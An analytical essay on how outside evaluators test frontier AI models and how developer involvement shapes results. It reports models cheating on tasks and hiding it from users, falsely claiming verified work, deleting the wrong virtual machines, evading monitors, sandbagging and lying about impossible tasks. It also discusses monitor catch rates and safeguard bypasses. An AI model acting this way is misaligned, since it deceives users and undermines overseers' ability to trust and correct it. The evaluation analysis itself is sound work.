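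METR could best protect its readers by publishing all three figures. On its own, 11.3 hours would have looked like an ordinary result, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. OpenAI's system card includes a summary of METR's report, labelled as OpenAI's own. The summary explains that the result depends heavily on how cheating is treated and that METR did not consider it robust, but it gives none of the figures, so readers can't tell how badly the measurement failed.

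METR also had access to the model's raw chain of thought, which can help evaluators detect cheating. According to OpenAI, when AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, the model often played down or omitted its cheating in messages to the user, but described the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the messages would probably have undercounted the cheating.

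Reading only the chain of thought is not enough either. On tasks with broken tools or impossible requirements, OpenAI tested an automated monitor that could read only the model's reasoning. In the cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often described the fault as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but the model then presented unverified work as finished. A reviewer needs the reasoning, the actions and the final answer to catch both kinds of concealment.

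### The evidence from OpenAI

METR had no usable time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores instead. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. METR's report does not address OpenAI's stronger claim, made in the system card, that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold.

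The long-term trend is weak evidence on this point because evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has broken from that trend. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's scores.

METR did not say which scores it had seen. The system card reports five benchmarks for AI self-improvement. OpenAI revised the suite they come from for this launch because some older tests had become too easy or contained unsolvable problems. In one benchmark, models try to find 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another, models have five hours to improve a small language model, and GPT-5.6 Sol often settled on a narrow set of strategies.

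These results fit METR's judgement, but an evaluator who relies on them still faces the problem of how to count cheating, because OpenAI has to deal with it too. In the five-hour test, a language model looks for invalid strategies and scores any run it classifies as cheating as zero. This is METR's standard rule, except that OpenAI applies it to its own model.

Outside testers provided some independent evidence, but about hacking rather than AI research. The security firm Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. AISI found a clearer gain, with the model completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Neither result suggests a model with a time horizon of 270 hours. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also placed the model above GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Mythos, but he was working from OpenAI's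 system card, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

OpenAI's summary of METR's report also offers an explanation that METR had not given. OpenAI believes the cheating may reflect improved instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible cause, since OpenAI found that misbehaviour could be more pronounced when prompts stressed it, and OpenAI suspects that the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributes. An evaluator could test this by varying the prompts and the reasoning settings to see whether the cheating changes. Improved instruction following is harder to accept as a cause, since METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task's instructions forbid.

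### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

OpenAI also shared incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, several of which the system card describes. In one, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and later admitted that unsaved work might be lost. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

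OpenAI's monitor grades such behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI simulated its own staff using the model, grade 3 behaviour occurred in about one coding task in 400, according to Transformer. Grade 4 is for acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has never seen GPT-5.6 Sol commit one.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such incidents, and expected it to catch worse problems too, including systematic power-seeking and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring, its openness about incidents, and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. An outside evaluator cannot fully check any of these practices.

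The argument has a gap because the incidents OpenAI caught do not show how many it missed. If a monitor catches 90% of careless violations, it might also catch 90% of carefully planned ones, or only 5%, and OpenAI's files would contain the same careless violations in both cases. To tell the difference, someone has to plant carefully planned violations and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI tests its monitor on synthetic grade 4 cases, and the catch rate on those is more relevant to METR's argument than any number of caught incidents like the deleted virtual machines.

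AISI's tests provide better support for METR's view. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning remained effective, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not yet reliably sustain a hidden strategy without being detected. It could also do little reasoning without a written chain of thought, solving maths problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes (a different measure from METR's time horizon). Any long plan would therefore have had to appear in the text the monitors read.

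Other findings are less comforting. In AISI's tests, the model sometimes anticipated how people might monitor it, and in some cases took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks. When AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued in only about 1% of cases, but in 76% of those it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without disclosing it to the user. Apollo Research found that the model said it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer notes that this could mean the model recognised fewer tests or that it kept quiet about them. Mowshowitz doubts that misalignment can be judged from the chain of thought, because this method can miss a model that hides its intentions or is not fully aware of what it is doing.

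METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The warning follows from METR's reason for reassurance. If visible misbehaviour is evidence that detection works, its disappearance is at least slight evidence that detection is failing, unless somebody can show why it disappeared. The developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned to hide it. METR says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

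The situation METR described may have arrived within three months. OpenAI published the system card for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. One of OpenAI's new tests measures how often a model goes beyond its assigned scope when facing a hard or impossible task. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. Astra can also do much more reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for maths.

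OpenAI may have trained the fault away, and nothing in these figures shows that Astra is hiding anything. But METR was reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's clumsiness, and that reassurance does not apply to a model that rarely slips and can reason for longer unseen. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

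## When the developer says the test was set up wrongly

A developer may say that the evaluator gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Such objections are often right, and an evaluator that ignores them could make a dangerous model look safe. The case for involving the developer is therefore strongest here, since the developer knows how it trained the model.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation. It cites 2024 work by METR in which, for some tasks where models act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

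Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, and this cap alone can change the result. AISI tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still improving at the highest budget. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget would complete about 16 with the larger one. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI saw the same pattern when it tested that model before release. Scores kept rising up to AISI's token limits, so they are only a lower bound on what the model can do.

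AISI could discover this without OpenAI's help by spending more. A fault in the harness is harder for an outsider to spot. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the information it needs. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model and might have blamed it for losing track.

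### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance advising outside evaluators to set up each test to suit the claim they want to make. OpenAI says that to find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a defined adversary could carry out.

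A set-up that suits one of these claims can be wrong for another. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI caps some hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. The cap makes the models comparable, and without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. On its cyber ranges, where it wants to know how far a model can get, AISI allows up to 40 times as many tokens.

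OpenAI also wants evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt at a break-in costs $100 and works 5% of the time, a criminal who keeps trying will pay about $2,000 per successful break-in. That may be worth paying, even though a score of 5% looks harmless.

Most of this advice makes a dangerous capability easier to find, so OpenAI is not simply asking for gentler tests. The advice on safeguards is more open to abuse. AISI's experts found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a harness to reapply it automatically. OpenAI accepts that evaluators should test attacks like this one, but warns that too large a budget could make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. This is true, but a company could use the same argument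 to dismiss almost any successful attack. An evaluator can protect itself by writing down which adversary it is imitating, and how much that adversary could spend, before the attack begins.

OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because many people will use the model there. This is a sensible minimum, but testing only in Codex could underestimate what a model can do. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much lower with Codex than with METR's usual harness. OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex to compare different companies' coding agents, which is harder to justify. OpenAI trains its models to work the way Codex does, and a rival's model might score lower in Codex for that reason alone.

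### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player, whether a person or a model, has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games. For official scores, the foundation uses a "Semi-Private" set of games that it does not publish.

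OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, attributes much of this to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also began dropping the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

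When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it both ways. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
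| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. Astra's score of 62.7% on this harness therefore measures how well it plays when it has to manage its own memory. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the developer. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and compact long sessions. The 99.9% score on this harness measures Astra together with those features.

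OpenAI announced in its launch post that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with a score of 99.9%. Many people then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Of the 92-point gap between the two scores, 55 points were Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness, and the other 37 came from running Astra on a different harness.

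ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models because the Standard harness is the same for every provider. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines such a system as one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It did not claim that either score showed Astra to be such a system.

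ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done part of the model's thinking for it. OpenAI's two settings differ from such a harness because they contain nothing about the games and any customer can switch them on. According to Noqta, François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows "general-purpose API settings available to all API users".

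OpenAI was right that the Standard harness understates what its customers can get from the model. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill, a safety evaluator would have to take the 99.9% seriously, because an attacker can use the same settings. But the 99.9% still isn't comparable with scores from another harness. ARC Prize handled this well. It ran the second harness itself instead of taking OpenAI's word for the improvement, and its testing policy now says that it labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately.

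The table also allows a partial check of OpenAI's explanation. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. That would support OpenAI's diagnosis. But the Provider Adapter also raised the score at no reasoning effort to 96.7%, although there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, probably caused much of that gain. OpenAI described a separate benefit from each setting, but both it and ARC Prize gave scores only for the two combined, so someone would need to test each setting alone to measure its effect.

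OpenAI began its investigation because low scores puzzled it. A company has less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score on a test it wants to do well on, so scores will drift upwards on a benchmark that corrects its set-up only when developers complain. ARC Prize also accepts donations and free use of models from the companies it tests, although its policy gives donors no say over methods or timing. The policy caps the cost of a single Semi-Private run at $10,000, but every Astra run cost more, and ARC Prize has not explained the exception in the policy or its post on Astra.

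The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, also endorsed Astra in OpenAI's launch post, calling it the best model the foundation had ever tested. He said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result came from the Provider Adapter harness, which his quotation does not mention.

### Checking an explanation with a control condition

If a developer says that a model's odd behaviour comes from how the evaluator set up the test, the evaluator can often check this with a control condition, a second version of the test that removes only the suspected cause. Apollo Research did something like this when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging.

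Apollo suggested to the model that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In one task where the model had a reason to score below 50%, it still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, according to OpenAI, and it scored 100% on two other sandbagging tests. Taken alone, these results look reassuring.

But Apollo also looked in the model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment. In the task with the 50% threshold, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples where the model was given a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the control samples, where it was given no such reason. In some of the samples with these signs, the model explicitly called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

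The control rules out the possibility that GPT-5.5 talks about tests all the time, since the control samples would then contain such talk too. The story about the consequences of a high score must have revealed that this was a test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly only because it recognized this.

The published figures narrow that suspicion further. GPT-5.5 got only 0.4% of the answers wrong. Even if every wrong answer fell in the 48% of samples with weaker or no signs of awareness, the error rate there would be only about 0.8%, assuming samples of equal size. The model therefore didn't sandbag noticeably even when it gave no clear sign of recognising the test. This control can't rule out that it recognised the test without writing that it had.

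Apollo's tests can catch a model that sandbags. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the older GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. If no model had ever failed tests of this kind, GPT-5.5's success would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't sandbag.

An older model can also serve as a control. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A developer might fairly object that real users rarely ask for the impossible, which is a good reason not to expect a 29% rate of lying in ordinary use. But the task was just as artificial for the older models, so the objection doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 lied so much more often.

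A control tests an explanation in the same way no matter who proposes it. If Apollo suspects that a model is hiding something, or OpenAI suspects that the prompt is confusing, each has to predict what will happen when the suspected cause is removed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 52% figure next to the more favorable scores in the system card and in its guidance to evaluators.

A change between models is easy to misread without a suitable control. GPT-5.6 Sol stated less awareness of testing than GPT-5.5, but Apollo warned that this doesn't necessarily mean it was less aware. Forkast reports that, at matched levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than GPT-5.5, and concludes that it had learned not to state its awareness. The comparison doesn't establish that, because an evaluator can only count reasoning that the model has written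 down.

### How METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models alone

METR has also tested models without any help from their developers. It marks three of its 2025 reports "No company involvement". They cover DeepSeek-V3 in February, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, and Qwen is Alibaba's family of models. All these models were already public, so these were not pre-deployment evaluations, and the comparison with METR's work on GPT-5 is imperfect.

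METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how METR handled elicitation. METR started from one of its standard harnesses, in which the model makes a plan, proposes six possible commands and rates them, and the harness runs the highest-rated one. DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools in the usual way, so METR told it to write its commands in marked code blocks. METR also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the record shown to the model at each step. METR checked these changes on a separate development set of tasks, then measured the model on tasks not used for tuning. This separation guards against the kind of failure Claude Opus 4.6 showed with its hand-crafted harness.

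METR found that its changes to the harness for DeepSeek-R1, which included removing earlier reasoning, improved performance on the development tasks. OpenAI later complained about the removal of earlier reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. Its advice to keep that reasoning may be right for OpenAI's models and wrong for others. Evaluators should try a developer's recommended setting and measure whether it helps.

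METR found answers in public documentation to some of the questions it might have asked DeepSeek. DeepSeek recommended setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0.5 and 0.7. METR used 1 after comparing it with 0.6 on the development tasks and finding no statistically significant difference.

DeepSeek-R1's time horizon was about 35 minutes, barely more than the 33 minutes of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. This surprised METR, because DeepSeek had reported gains of 30 and 38 percentage points over V3 on two tests of competitive programming. But DeepSeek had also reported gains of only 7 and 3 points on two other programming benchmarks. Those smaller gains fit METR's result better and make it less likely that METR's harness had wasted the model's reasoning. METR also saw the model invent the results of tools it had never called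 and fail repeatedly to fix its own code. METR suspected that the model lacked training for long tasks and that even basic training of this kind could improve it considerably.

METR called its elicitation moderate and said it was difficult to be confident that the results represented the model's full capabilities. It had improved the results noticeably in less than a week, which suggests that a longer effort would have improved them further. DeepSeek's engineers might have known of a better harness, or known that none existed.

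Sandbagging was a larger gap. METR did not try to rule out that DeepSeek-R1 could misrepresent its abilities, and it acknowledged that its tests were not robust to sandbagging. METR could ask GPT-5's developer about the model's training, but it had no such answers from DeepSeek, though those would also have been hard to check.

Working alone also had advantages. To keep its private tasks out of DeepSeek's training data, METR ran the tests through another company's servers, so DeepSeek never saw them. The servers were sometimes unstable, and METR had to exclude about 3% of runs. METR could also publish its harness design, its doubts and a selection of transcripts without anyone's approval. And because DeepSeek had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who distrusts the 35-minute result can build a better harness or train the model further and test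 it again, which outsiders can't do with an unreleased checkpoint.

A rough estimate was also good enough for DeepSeek-R1. METR estimated that the model was roughly level with the leading models of September 2024 and well behind a version of Claude released that October, so a modest underestimate would not have hidden a new danger. Relying on the same week of elicitation would be much riskier for the most capable model in the world.

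These reports cannot show how much difference the developer's help makes, because METR tested different models with and without it. A fairer trial would have two teams of evaluators test the same unreleased model, let only one team consult the developer, and compare their scores and conclusions.

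## When the developer interprets and outsiders review: gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk reports

In most of the cases so far, an outside evaluator ran the tests and the developer commented on the results. Sometimes the developer runs the tests and argues that its model is safe enough, and outsiders look for weaknesses in the argument. OpenAI arranged such a review before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk.

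Under this arrangement, the public can tell the developer's case from the reviewer's objections because each is signed. But the developer also chooses the question, the tests and most of the evidence, so a reviewer can be right about everything it saw and still miss something important.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this work confirmation and makes a good case for it. The people who designed a test may not notice that it measures the wrong thing. For example, a test of knowledge about pathogens might measure general microbiology, which is weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon. An outsider can spot this by reading the questions. Outsiders can also find gaps in the argument, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

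The Frontier Model Forum describes three forms of confirmation and admits that each has limits. Replication, or rerunning the developer's tests, is expensive and may require secrets the developer won't share. A methodology review examines the design of the tests but can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran them. A holistic review follows the whole argument from results to conclusion, but it relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they actually work.

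The Forum suggests that outside confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near one might also need tests that outsiders design. This is sensible, but it usually relies on the developer's own tests to estimate how far the model is from the threshold.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b and train the model further. OpenAI points out in the model card that it cannot revoke access or add safeguards after release, and that attackers could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests or train it specifically to do harm. Testing only the released version would therefore miss much of the risk.

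OpenAI's own researchers acted as attackers, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology and hacking, then assessed whether it reached "High" capability in either field under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI concluded that it did not, and released gpt-oss.

OpenAI invited outsiders to criticise these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. This is a good reason not to ask a small non-profit to repeat the training, but a weaker reason not to let outsiders test the fine-tuned model, which takes much less computing. OpenAI already gives some testers models that answer harmful requests, so it has ways to handle the security risk of sharing one.

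According to METR (2025), the reviewers first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. They then questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also left out some better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result.

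METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. The table gives METR's count of what OpenAI implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Implemented, of all made | Implemented, of those marked high-urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | None made |

The total is eight, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference is probably the high-urgency request for information, which METR considered only partly addressed.

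Several of the changes affected the evidence itself. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, so a fault in this test could have affected the classification. METR asked for more checks on it, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because an earlier one had overestimated performance. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, and OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. The corrected test should lower scores and the new training data should raise them, so METR was not simply pushing for a more alarming or a milder result.

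OpenAI declined about half of the recommendations and says it published its reasons. It had dropped safeguards from the scope of the review, which may explain why it did not adopt METR's suggestion about them. The most important recommendation it declined was to set clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

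Without the thresholds, METR could judge whether OpenAI had measured the model well, but not whether the scores were low enough. Pre-registering thresholds stops a company from moving them after seeing the results, but outsiders can confirm that they stayed the same only if they have a copy. METR suggests a workable compromise, in which companies may update their thresholds but show them to the public or reviewers before each evaluation.

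OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore can't see how OpenAI's paper changed on the point where METR was least satisfied.

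### Anthropic's first sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 acting against their developer's intentions in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had already released both models, so the review could not affect that decision.

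METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material that Anthropic shared and METR read: the full report, Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from the tests of the models' alignment, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

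METR found the redactions small and justified, and it confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only two pieces of redacted information were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. (Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in algorithms.) At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR, so readers know which steps of the argument they can't check. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates either.

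METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. One question was whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company.

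An honest developer had given a wrong assurance on a point that supported its main argument, and it found the error only because an outsider asked a second question. This should make readers more cautious about OpenAI's unverified answers on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the Anthropic review, METR tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee is unlikely to know about every part of a model's training.

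METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about how strongly some of the evidence supported this. For example, Anthropic cited trials in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that Anthropic would find subtle or rare ones. METR also thought evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed. It rejected the argument that a model that is easy to trick into breaking its rules must also be unreliable at complex tasks, since the two are largely separate.

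Over successive drafts, METR's objections fell from 23 to 12, and those it called significant fell from six to three. Anthropic revised the report in response to some objections and answered others in discussion. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and did not change it.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks both Anthropic's labels for the redactions and its reasons for making them. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR thought Anthropic could safely publish some information from one of the passages. METR said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

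Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been in the report. Marked redactions don't protect readers from this kind of omission, because nothing in the report shows that a fact was left out. METR's review made some of the omitted facts public. For instance, Anthropic had told METR that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR rightly became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

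METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections were that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It rated itself "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

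METR supported the first objection with its own results. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, though it cautioned that it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. Still, a reviewer that also tests models can notice behaviour missing from the developer's case.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main possible source of misaligned goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. The two major objections remained. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the earlier review, so readers can see what was wrong with Anthropic's original reasoning before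 METR helped improve it.

In its summary of the review, METR (2026) adds that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but this kind of evidence isn't available before a release. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's case would have justified releasing the model.

### A survey of sixteen employees

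Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also covered the risk that AI might automate research and development. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them thought it could.

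METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little this established. There were no specific redactions for METR to review, but Anthropic gave it a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR found that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 had put the chance that the model met the threshold at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did.

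The sample was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. METR's earlier experiments with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, contacting only these five could bias the result. If other employees had misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction, nobody would have asked them to reconsider.

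In its March review, METR accepted Anthropic's account and wrote that all five changed their answers to negative ones. While preparing the May review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. One missing answer hardly changes the risk, but METR didn't catch the mistake in March because it was working from Anthropic's summary.

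METR also questioned the conclusion Anthropic drew from its survey, and better survey data would not have resolved this objection. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people still chose the overall direction.

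METR (2026) says that on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Its review rates agreement with a claim separately from the quality of the reasoning, which is helpful because a reader who saw only "Agree" might assume that Anthropic had proved its case.

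METR rated none of its objections "critical", a label it reserves for objections serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. But METR says it would probably have used the label if it had had neither outside evidence nor the additional evidence Anthropic supplied.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the 16 participants and to mention that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements, so it dropped those two objections from its updated review before Anthropic had published the changes. The updated review therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic made them. By the time it came out, Anthropic also had a newer, more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

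### How far the conclusions rest on the developer's word

Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews, although METR says this control was mainly meant for removing sensitive information. METR was allowed to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, and to disclose any redactions. This made a silent veto harder, because people would have noticed if an announced review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

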